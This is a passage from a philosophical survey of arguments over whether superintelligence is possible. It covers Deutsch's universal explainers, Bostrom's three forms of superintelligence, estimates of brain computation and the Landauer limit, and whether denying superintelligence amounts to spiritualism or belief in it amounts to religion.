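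Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour can be learned, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy maintains that the theorem shows only that some functions can't be learned. He also praises van Rooij and colleagues for stating their argument formally, because this made it possible to find the flaw.

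### Evolution and human-likeness

The same paper argues from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. Guerzhoy says that someone who thinks the mind is physical, but also thinks that producing such creatures is intractable, has two options. They can believe that an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps adding that only creatures who had such luck exist to wonder about it. Or they can give up the assumption behind the intractability results, that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. He thinks that doubting the assumption would be more reasonable, though few computer scientists doubt it. A simpler response is to conclude that producing such creatures was never intractable.

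Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution didn't solve Dr. Ingenia's problem, because there were no humans whose behaviour it could learn from. Instead, it preserved traits that helped organisms survive and reproduce. That answer would make their theorem compatible with our existence, but the theorem then wouldn't rule out engineers doing something similar. They could build a system that learns from the results of its own actions, or use artificial evolution to select programs that solve problems. Neither method requires matching a sample of human behaviour.

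The theorem also would not apply to brain emulation, even if the proof were sound. Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do in various situations. Someone who scanned a brain would see how it works, which is much more informative than behaviour alone.

Superintelligence is even further from the theorem's subject, because a superintelligence doesn't have to be human-like. A theorem about how hard it is to imitate people would not show how hard it is to surpass them. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess better than any human partly because it makes moves that strong human players wouldn't consider. Those moves are all mistakes by Dr. Ingenia's standard.

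## Whether there is room above the human level

Someone can accept that AlphaZero plays chess better than any human and still think that no machine could surpass us in kind. On this view, people have already crossed the only threshold that matters, so a machine could match us but not surpass us in any fundamental way. David Deutsch, the best-known defender of this view, argues from his principle about universal computers that machines could surpass us only in speed and memory. The same principle supports the case that machines can match us.

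### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that everything that thinks, human or artificial, does so by guessing explanations and criticising the guesses. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any universal computer can carry out every computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
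3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. So people can think anything that a machine can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can raise human speed and memory to the machine's level.

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that can be explained. He concludes that we needn't worry about machines as far above us as we are above insects.

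The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, part of the world has no explanation we could ever grasp, and he thinks believing this is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

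His argument has one big advantage over most claims that humans are at a limit, because the limit it proposes isn't arbitrary. A simple pocket calculator isn't universal, but a cheap laptop and the largest supercomputer both are, and no computer is more universal than the laptop. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, says that some experts regard the human level as special because of this kind of reasoning, not because of human vanity.

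### What can be computed in a lifetime

Universality concerns what a computer could do eventually. Suppose a salesman has to visit 30 cities and return home by the shortest route. There are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes, so a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 140 trillion years. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch accepts that we couldn't solve many travelling-salesman problems within the age of the universe.

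People have solved much larger route problems by using better methods. In 2006 a team of mathematicians and computer scientists finished proving that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points. Nobody could have done this by checking every route, however fast the computer. So one universal computer can far outperform another by being faster or by using a better method.

Deutsch's views about people similarly imply that two universal explainers can perform very differently. Patel asked him how everyone could be a universal explainer when more than a fifth of American adults struggle with tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that nearly all of them have adequate brains and lack only the right "software", which they could acquire if their culture or their wishes were different. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never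 want it enough to learn it. Patel was sceptical, partly because identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores. But even if Deutsch is right, nothing in his argument limits how large the difference in performance can be.

He also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, if someone could rewire it in enough detail. If so, apes differ from us mainly in software, and that is mainly why a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory. The universality of our brains therefore doesn't rule out minds that stand above us as we stand above apes. To rule them out, Deutsch also has to claim that no possible software is better than ours at finding explanations, except by being faster or using more memory. The travelling-salesman problem makes this doubtful, since one method of solving it can be much better than another on the same computer.

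Readers of the post about Deutsch also objected that a patient person, like Searle in his room, could work through every step of a superintelligent program and have no idea what it was thinking. One reader allowed that he might come to understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to his brain, so that it became part of his mind. But he doubted that he could then explain what he understood to his present self, any more than he could explain the mathematics of semiconductors to himself in kindergarten.

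Deutsch's argument ends with the claim that technology can equalise the speed and memory of people and machines. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Chalmers expects that a brain which keeps its biological core will eventually fall behind systems without one. Even if Chalmers is wrong, an enhanced person wouldn't count against superintelligence, because he uses present-day humans as his standard and counts a brain with computer implants as an artificial system. On those terms, some people in Deutsch's future become superintelligent along with the machines.

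### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- A *speed superintelligence* is a mind like ours that runs much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system, including any present human organisation.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better. Bostrom compares the difference to the one between humans and other animals.

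Deutsch's argument counts only against quality superintelligence. A collective superintelligence could consist entirely of minds like ours. No single person knows how to build an airliner from raw materials, but a large enough group does. A group of artificial minds could also grow much faster than a human group, because it takes more than twenty years to raise and train a physicist but perhaps a few minutes to copy a program that already knows physics. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

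A common reply is that speed alone achieves little. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tested this, and that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decently. He adds that an old processor can be too slow to recognise live speech, but a faster version of the same processor could.

Walsh seems more likely to be right about the dog, which can't represent the rules of chess however long it has. But his example makes it harder to deny that quality superintelligence is possible. If a fast dog would still fall short of us, we have something other than speed that dogs lack or have less of. Anyone who thinks no machine could have more of it than we do needs a reason to believe that we have the maximum possible amount. Deutsch answers that the ability to create explanations is all or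 nothing. But even if every explainer can eventually find every explanation, some may need far fewer guesses than others.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thought people used the term to mean human-level intelligence, which he considered highly specialised and general only in our own eyes. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't search through or remember enough positions.

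Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that every finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that brains are "extremely general" because they are approximately Turing machines and could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

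LeCun's remark is compatible with machines matching or surpassing us. He did call predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional, but that is a claim about dates. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes replacing AGI as the goal with a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do. The system would also learn useful tasks that we can't do at all.

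They argue that Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. In reply to Hassabis, they say that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its time, memory and attention are finite, so it can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

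Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "general". Hassabis uses the word for what a brain could learn without limits, and LeCun uses it for what a brain can learn with the limits it has, so they could both be right. But LeCun's point is more useful for judging how much room there is above the human level. If natural selection made us specialists in surviving, we have little reason to think that we are near the best possible performance at topology or tax law.

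Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists beat generalists. They say a system that divides a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. This doesn't rule out a superintelligence, which only has to outdo us at the finitely many tasks people perform. A machine that used 20 megawatts could devote 20 watts, the power a whole human brain uses, to each of a million tasks. It might beat every human at all of them, even if it lost to a specialist that spent all 20 megawatts on one.

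### Kelly and Chalmers on a human ceiling

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly suspects that the limit of intelligence could be very close to the human level, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He points out that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity known to science are finite, and infers that each dimension of intelligence is finite too.

Each dimension of intelligence may be finite, but we can't infer from that where its limit is. Speed has a limit too, as a reader of The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out, but light travels about 25 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter.

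As Chalmers says, it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit of intelligence. Human brains roughly tripled in size over about the last three million years. This is no evidence that they reached the best possible design, since they could have stopped growing because larger brains needed too much food or made birth too dangerous.

Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that we are at a local maximum, a design that no small change would improve even though much better designs exist. Evolution does get stuck this way. The human eye has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run in front of the retina and must pass back through it. In an octopus eye the fibres run behind the retina, so there is no blind spot, but natural selection can't easily turn our kind of eye into theirs because the intermediate forms would probably give worse vision. Chalmers replies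 that intelligence can vary in so many ways that a path upwards probably exists. Designers can also move straight to a distant design without building everything in between, which he calls "hill-leaping".

Kelly's other objection is that the equivalence of all universal computers ignores time, which matters a great deal in real life. Two very different computers won't think equally well in real time, so he expects that only something like living tissue could think very much as humans do. He adds that the closer engineers get to living tissue, the cheaper it becomes to make a human instead, which takes nine months.

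This objection applies to copying people exactly, but a superintelligence doesn't have to think as people do. A machine can also run faster than what it imitates, as when a modern laptop imitates a 1980s games console faster than the original ran. Pregnancy takes nine months to produce a baby, and each new adult expert takes as long to produce as the last.

Kelly doesn't really deny that minds could exceed ours in some respects. His list of possible minds includes one like a human mind but faster, which he calls the easiest to imagine, and a global mind made of millions of simpler ones. These are close to Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligence. But Kelly thinks such minds will be too varied and alien for "superhuman" to be a helpful name.

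### Speed and computing power in brains and chips

Bostrom compares the speeds of brains and computers. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor's clock ticks about two billion times a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second, while computers can communicate by light. Light in an optical fibre covers about 250 kilometres in the time the fastest nerve signal takes to cross 15 centimetres of brain, so a computer could be that long and still send a signal from end to end about as quickly as one crosses a brain.

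Most nerve cells fire far less often than they can. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), firing more than about three times a second on average would take more energy than the brain uses. The same page gives the physicist Karlheinz Meier's calculation of where the energy goes. A hundred billion nerve cells, each firing once a second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules per firing, use 10 watts. A quadrillion synapses, the connections between cells, each receiving one signal a second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal, use another 10 watts.

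A tick of a microprocessor's clock and the firing of a nerve cell aren't equivalent, since one nerve cell combines signals from thousands of others. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the brain's total computing power. Their estimates depend heavily on what they count as an operation:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Jumps of nerve signals between gaps in the fibres' insulation | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
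| "Calculations" by the brain as a whole | 10¹⁶ |
| High-precision arithmetic, at the brain's maximum | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Arithmetic in a detailed simulation of every synapse | about 10²¹ |

Ralph Merkle calculated the lowest figure in 1989 by dividing 10 watts by the energy of each jump. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives 10¹⁶, and *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 6 × 10¹⁸. The highest follows from *Energetics of the brain and AI*, which estimates that simulating one small piece of a nerve cell in detail takes 1.2 million operations a second. The highest estimate is about 500,000 times the lowest, so none of them deserves much weight on its own.

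In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations a second on a standard test. That exceeds two of the four estimates, but Frontier needed about 20 megawatts, a million times as much power as a brain. Computers use a lot of their energy to move data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that one operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching a single bit from the main memory takes about 5,000. So fetching one 16-bit number takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Brains largely avoid this energy use because synapses both store and process information.

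### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that anything that erases a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Experimenters confirmed this in 2012, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021). The minimum energy is

E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so erasing one bit there takes at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. If it spent all of that on erasing bits as efficiently as physics allows, it could erase

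20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Real brains are far less efficient than this if we count nerve impulses. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that one impulse uses about 23 picojoules, enough to erase nearly eight billion bits at the limit. The estimates in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* imply that switching one logic gate on a chip takes between 35,000 and 35 million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit at room temperature. A lower estimate, in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, is about 3,500 times the minimum.

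*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* reaches a very different conclusion. It multiplies its estimate of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second by 128 bits erased per operation, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts. Since the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, it would be using about 1.26 times the minimum. But nerve cells don't do high-precision arithmetic, so this minimum applies more to a digital computer that imitates a brain than to the brain itself. With the estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same method gives a minimum of about 0.004 watts, and the brain would be using nearly 800 times that.

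Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit, but it doesn't cap how many bits can be erased. Even if brains were almost perfectly efficient, a machine with a million times the power could erase a million times as many. The limit also applies only to operations that lose information. Adding 2 and 3 loses some, because the answer 5 could also have come from 1 and 4. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy per step than Landauer's minimum, though nobody has built a practical one yet.

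### From more computation to better thinking

Physics allows far more computation than a brain performs, but more computation does not by itself produce more intelligence. A computer could use all its 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second just to count upwards, which takes no intelligence. In the salesman's problem, a computer a million times faster than the earlier one would still need about 140 million years to check every route for 30 cities. A good mathematician with a laptop would easily beat it by using a better method.

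Extra computation helps only if some method turns it into better performance. For speed and collective superintelligence, the method is simply to take a program that thinks as well as a person and run it faster or run many copies. The figures for brains and chips therefore support those two forms fairly directly. Quality superintelligence needs better ways of thinking, and measurements in watts can't show whether those exist. The 2016 preprint *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sensibly starts instead with research on human expertise and examines how AI could improve on it.

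Some methods benefit from more computation. Chess programs, for example, generally play better when they have longer to search. It would be strange if chess and similar games were the only tasks where this happens. But the benefit could differ greatly from task to task, and nobody can work it out from the hardware alone.

### Limits on any mind

Draughts, Yampolskiy's example, leaves almost as little room above the human level as noughts and crosses. Computer scientists solved the game in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, so no superintelligence could have been far better than him.

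Chaos limits forecasting because small differences in a chaotic system's starting conditions grow exponentially. If an error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow even faster, and many meteorologists think that nobody could predict the weather on a particular day much more than two weeks ahead. A superintelligence could still be much better than we are at deciding what to do when the forecast is uncertain.

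If Fox is right, no machine could solve an uncomputable problem, though a machine might solve computable ones in fewer steps than we can. Yampolskiy points out that every level of difficulty has plenty of solvable problems.

The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth, and a processor can perform tens of millions of steps in that time. A planet-sized computer would therefore have to work more like a society of separate minds than a single one.

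Experiments also take time. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", and he says nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking. If a research project needs one year of thought and nine years of waiting for results, a machine that thought a million times faster would finish in nine years instead of ten. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the company then had to test it, and American regulators didn't authorise it until December.

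A better thinker might need fewer experiments, or design quicker ones. It could also run many at once if it had enough laboratories. But even a superintelligence might have to wait ten years to find out whether a drug is still safe after that long.

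## Whether denying the possibility is spiritualism

The speed of light and the slowness of drug trials have nothing to do with souls. Yet some defenders of superintelligence think that anyone who denies its possibility must believe in something like a soul. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is physical.
2. People can in principle build any physical thing, and then improve on it.
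3. So people can in principle build something far more intelligent than a human.
4. So anyone who denies this must think that the human mind isn't physical.

### Who makes the charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to this argument in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that human brains are amazing but "aren't magic". They argue that because brains have parts, people can in principle understand the parts and build computers that do the same things. They think people who doubt this are repeating the mistake of the vitalists, who believed that living things contain a special principle that lifeless matter lacks.

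Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Lord Kelvin, one of the founders of thermodynamics. Kelvin thought that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Friedrich Wöhler had made urea, a component of urine, by purely chemical means in 1828, though they note that some historians give this a small role in the decline of vitalism. Kelvin knew nothing about DNA or the sliding fibres that contract a muscle. In their view, he mistook his ignorance for a fact about living things, and people who find intelligence mysterious make the same mistake today.

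But vitalism isn't quite spiritualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) points out that a vital force would be neither physical nor mental, so someone could believe in one without believing in souls.

Other writers make parts of the charge. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), the writer Sam Harris argues for superintelligence from the assumptions that people will keep innovating and that general intelligence comes only from physical matter. The survey also quotes a complaint that "a kind of denialism is emerging" among AI researchers. Mind Matters (2022), a website of the Discovery Institute, quotes an interview in which the physicist Max Tegmark spoke of "carbon chauvinism." But he was objecting to the assumption that only things made of carbon can have subjective experience, which is a different question from whether only such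 things can be intelligent.

None of these writers calls the deniers spiritualists. The word does appear in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, but there it means the nineteenth-century movement.

Some believers in the soul accept the inference. The Fox News opinion piece *Artificial intelligence will lead to the human soul, not destroy it* says that if only physical matter exists, it is "inevitable" that AI would exceed human capabilities. Someone who agrees can then argue from the impossibility of superintelligence to the existence of something non-physical, an argument that also relies on step 2.

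### Why the inference fails

Step 2 is false as a general rule. Light is physical, and nobody can build anything that travels faster. In thermodynamics, Kelvin's own subject, an engine that takes in heat from boiling water and releases it into freezing water can turn at most about 27% of that heat into work. A physicist who says nobody will ever exceed that limit isn't appealing to spirits.

A defender can replace step 2 with a narrower claim, that people can in principle build and improve on brains. That claim is much more plausible, but it needs the arguments about computation and about the brain's constraints. Someone can reject either argument without believing in a soul or anything else nonphysical. They can say that the brain does something no computer can do, or that nothing could think much better than we do. If the question is whether people could actually build a superintelligence,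 they can also say that nobody will obtain an adequate model of the brain, or that learning to behave like a human would take too long.

Even writers who start from materialism usually add other assumptions to it. The French philosopher François Kammerer (2013), in *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique*, argues that an atheist materialist should take seriously the possibility that technology will one day produce a godlike being. Materialism alone is not enough for his argument, which also relies on assumptions he states openly, including a functionalist view of the mind and optimism about progress in AI.

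According to an essay in The New Atlantis, either the mind is a Turing machine or the highest aims of AI research are impossible. The second option doesn't require a soul, because a mind could be physical and still be impossible for any Turing machine to imitate, as Penrose believes.

If step 2 were true, deniers would be wrong, but it wouldn't follow that they believed in anything non-physical. Someone who says 1,001 is prime is mistaken, because it is 7 × 11 × 13, but they have probably missed the factors rather than rejected multiplication. In the same way, a physicalist can fail to see what follows from physicalism.

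Physicalism rules out one kind of denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains physicalism with David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but two pictures can't differ in these ways unless their dots differ. If physicalism is true, thoughts depend on physical facts as the symmetry depends on the dots. So a physicalist can't say that an exact copy of a person, assembled cell by cell, would be unable to think merely because people had manufactured it.

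So the charge of spiritualism has some force against people who say nothing artificial could ever match a human. It has much less against those who deny only superintelligence, because they can accept that the copy would think and still doubt that anyone could greatly improve on it.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* suggests asking doubters to prove that superintelligence could never arise. That is fair to ask of someone who calls it impossible, but a doubter who is merely unconvinced by the case for it has made no such claim and has even less need to appeal to a soul.

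### What the deniers believe

Landgrebe and Smith, who call AGI mathematically impossible, reject the charge of spiritualism. They note that defenders of AGI use the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle to counter the suggestion that intelligence involves something non-physical. They reply that "we never make this suggestion" and describe their position, which they call nomological monism, as "a version of strict materialism".

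They don't identify what lets brains cope with new situations when machines can't. This is a gap in their argument, but the unexplained difference could still be physical, so it would be unfair to infer that they are vitalists without admitting it.

In *The Myth of AI*, the philosopher Robert Hanna (2024) makes the stronger claim that digital technology could not match or surpass the mental powers of rational human animals "even in principle", because those powers are essentially embodied. This argument depends on our being living animals, so a soul that could exist without a body would not support it. The argument applies only to digital systems and leaves open whether someone could build an artificial animal.

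Pinker is an especially clear counterexample to the charge of spiritualism. In his debate with Aaronson on the blog Shtetl-Optimized, he denied that superintelligence is a coherent idea. Yet he has argued for decades that thinking is information processing in the brain.

The charge of spiritualism does fit some people. *Powers of the soul beyond AI* argues that humans can see by insight that a relation between concepts is necessarily true, and can create things that don't derive from anything already in the world. It attributes these powers to the soul and denies that language models have them.

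| Critic | Ground for denial or doubt | Does it need anything non-physical? |
|---|---|---|
| Dembski | The mind isn't a mechanism, and some of its ideas come from beyond the physical world | Yes |
| *Powers of the soul beyond AI* | Insight and real creativity are powers of the soul | Yes |
| Ross | No purely physical process is thinking | Yes, but he allows that machines could match our results |
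| Lucas | People can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that a given machine can't prove | Not as a premise, though he concludes that minds aren't machines |
| Penrose | The brain uses a process that no computer can imitate | No; he thinks the process is physical |
| Hanna | Human mental powers are essentially embodied | Not a separate soul |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence | No; they are materialists |
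| Van Rooij and colleagues | Learning to behave like a human is intractable | No; they treat thinking as computation |
| Deutsch | People can already understand anything that anyone can explain | No |
| Hoel | Improving one ability makes others worse | No |
| Kelly, in The Technium | Intelligence has many dimensions, and costs and limits constrain them | No |
| Pinker | The idea bundles together abilities that need not belong together | No |

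Only the arguments of Dembski, Ross and *Powers of the soul beyond AI* require something non-physical, and Ross doesn't deny superintelligence in the functional sense. The table includes only people who have published arguments, so it doesn't show why most members of the public who doubt superintelligence do so. Belief in a soul may well be more common among them.

Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known believers in superintelligence, also recognised that his critics had many different reasons. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces his list of fourteen criticisms. One is "The Criticism from Theism", and others concern failure rates and government regulation.

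### Whether the defenders are the real dualists

Some critics direct the charge of spiritualism at believers in AI instead. Mind Matters (2025) argues that these believers think of the mind as software, and of software as information rather than matter. It says their own logic would lead them to conclude that the mind is an immaterial soul.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) makes a more careful comparison. Descartes thought the mind acts on the body through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. The paper says that researchers who picture a software mind in a hardware body think in much the same way. It recommends a different theory of intelligence and proposes an upper bound on intelligent behaviour, but it doesn't conclude that AI is impossible.

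This is a useful warning against talking about software as if it could do anything without hardware. But a running program is a pattern in what the hardware does, like the symmetry in Lewis's picture, and not a separate kind of thing that acts on the hardware. A printer can reproduce the picture in ink and a screen can reproduce it in light, and neither requires anything nonphysical. Most physicalists accept that quite different materials could support the same thoughts, and this doesn't make them dualists.

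### Whether physicalism is a scientific result

Dembski believes that the mind is partly non-physical, so he is a spiritualist in the philosophical sense. Whether that counts against him depends on how good the case for physicalism is.

Scientists have not established physicalism in the way they have established the age of the Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a metaphysical thesis and compares it to the ancient Greek philosopher Thales's claim that everything is water. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a worldview "based in science", which is weaker than saying that scientists have established it.

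It's also hard to say what physicalism means. The philosopher Carl Hempel posed a dilemma. If "physical" means whatever present-day physics describes, then physicalism is false, because that physics is incomplete. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, then the claim is nearly empty, because nobody knows what a finished physics will contain, and it might even treat minds as something basic.

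Some physicalists answer that present-day physics is complete in the respects that matter, or at least that it's reasonable to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that "physical" can't just mean "described by the physics we have now". Its example is the "impetus" that medieval physics used to explain the flight of a thrown stone, which the thrower was supposed to have given it. Impetus doesn't exist, but if it did, it would be physical.

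A better reply is that people can understand a word without being able to define it. Hempel's dilemma shows that two definitions of "physical" fail, but people understood the word "water" long before chemists knew what water was made of. Other philosophers suggest that physical properties are those that aren't mental at the most basic level. This isn't a complete definition, since it would count a vital force as physical, but it captures much of what physicalists and dualists disagree about.

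The choice of definition can affect whether physicalism is true. According to one objection, someone could know all the physics of colour vision and still not know what it's like to see blue. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that this is plausible for someone who knows all of present-day physical science, but much harder to judge for someone who knows a complete future physics.

The debate about superintelligence depends only on the narrower claim that nothing non-physical changes what people say and do. The physiology of nerve cells supports this claim, so someone who defends the possibility of superintelligence can grant that physicalism as a whole is metaphysics and still have good evidence against Dembski.

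Philosophers are divided about physicalism. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 51.9% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, 32.1% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 15.9% gave other answers. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group completed the survey, and most of them worked in English-speaking countries. These results can't settle whether physicalism is true, but they make it hard to attribute the rejection of physicalism to ignorance.

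The survey also undermines the assumption that people reject physicalism because they are religious. In it, 556 respondents favoured non-physicalism and 335 favoured theism, so at least 221 of the non-physicalists did not favour theism.

Building a superintelligence wouldn't settle the question either. It would refute anyone who said no machine could perform as well as a mind with a soul, but it wouldn't show whether the machine was conscious. The columnist Ross Douthat, in *Metaphysical flux*, thinks AI could leave people more uncertain about such questions. If a machine has all the abilities we associate with consciousness and isn't conscious, Darwinians have to explain what consciousness evolved to do. If it is conscious, engineers have created consciousness without knowing how it works.

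Calling a view spiritualism doesn't refute it. Biologists later showed that Kelvin was wrong about living things by making discoveries about cells and molecules, not by calling his view "vitalism". Yudkowsky and Soares do give a reason, which is that scientists have repeatedly found ordinary explanations for things that once seemed ineffable, including fire and the chemistry of life. That history is good evidence against a special ingredient in the brain. It is weaker evidence about what engineers can build, because understanding something doesn't always make it possible to improve on it.

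### The charge that belief in superintelligence is religious

Critics make a similar accusation against believers in superintelligence. Kelly writes in The Technium that the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover rests on five assumptions with no basis in evidence, which makes it "more akin to a religious belief". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski have also compared such beliefs to religion.

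Comparing the expectation to a religion adds little to Kelly's case. Whether the expectation is justified depends on the evidence for the five assumptions, not on whether it resembles a religion. We can say that a gambler's faith in a lucky number is unjustified without calling it a religion.

Dembski calls AGI an idol and says the real issue is its delusional effect on its "worshippers", who reduce humans to machines and so denigrate humanity. He adds that beliefs govern what people think and do whether or not they are true. By the same reasoning, belief in AGI could have bad effects even if AGI were possible, so this complaint gives no reason to think AGI is impossible. He needs his separate argument that the mind isn't a mechanism to show that.

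The accusation has become common in the last year or so. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) writes of technology "prophets" who present a godlike superintelligence as inevitable. In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) says that the founders of leading AI companies share a "millenarian pursuit of quasi-divine superintelligence". He also quotes an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager that called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a dream of freeing the mind from its "material coil".

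A Catholic version appears in Aleteia's *Why the ideology of AI looks so much like religion* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor argues that modern people think of themselves as sealed off from any meaning outside them. According to Aleteia, they still long for something beyond themselves, so they turn the Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world) into the rapture and the uploaded mind into the resurrection. It says these ideas "are religion" rather than parodies of it.

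Émile Torres, a philosopher who grew up evangelical and left the faith, also explains the belief by a need for meaning. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes Torres attributing it to a "bunch of 20th-century atheists" whose lives lacked the meaning that religion provides. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for overlapping movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that Torres considers the group effectively a "secular religion", and that critics find the category too broad or slanted to be useful.

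Torres may be right about why some people came to believe in superintelligence, but a belief can have a bad origin and still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves.

Some writers explain the belief in superintelligence without arguing about whether it is true. Webworm's *Silicon Valley Has a God Problem* asks readers to take the author's word, and a neuroscientist's, that superintelligence won't arise from language models, and then turns to where the belief comes from. C. S. Lewis, a Christian writer, used the term Bulverism, after his imaginary character Ezekiel Bulver, for explaining why people are mistaken without first showing that they are.

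The charge is literally true of a few people. In 2017 Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, filed papers for a church called Way of the Future, whose purpose was to develop and worship an artificial superintelligence. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in 2021, gave its remaining money to a civil rights fund, and announced in 2023 that he was restarting it with a "couple thousand people".

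He seems to be unusual. Mind Matters (2019), though critical of AI and sympathetic to Christianity, says that only a few AI professionals worship AI and that they get a lot of attention because they are odd. Avital Balwit (2026) writes in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* that "building God" is a running joke at parties in the San Francisco area and that nobody she has met means it literally. She works for the head of Anthropic, so she has an interest in making the field sound sensible.

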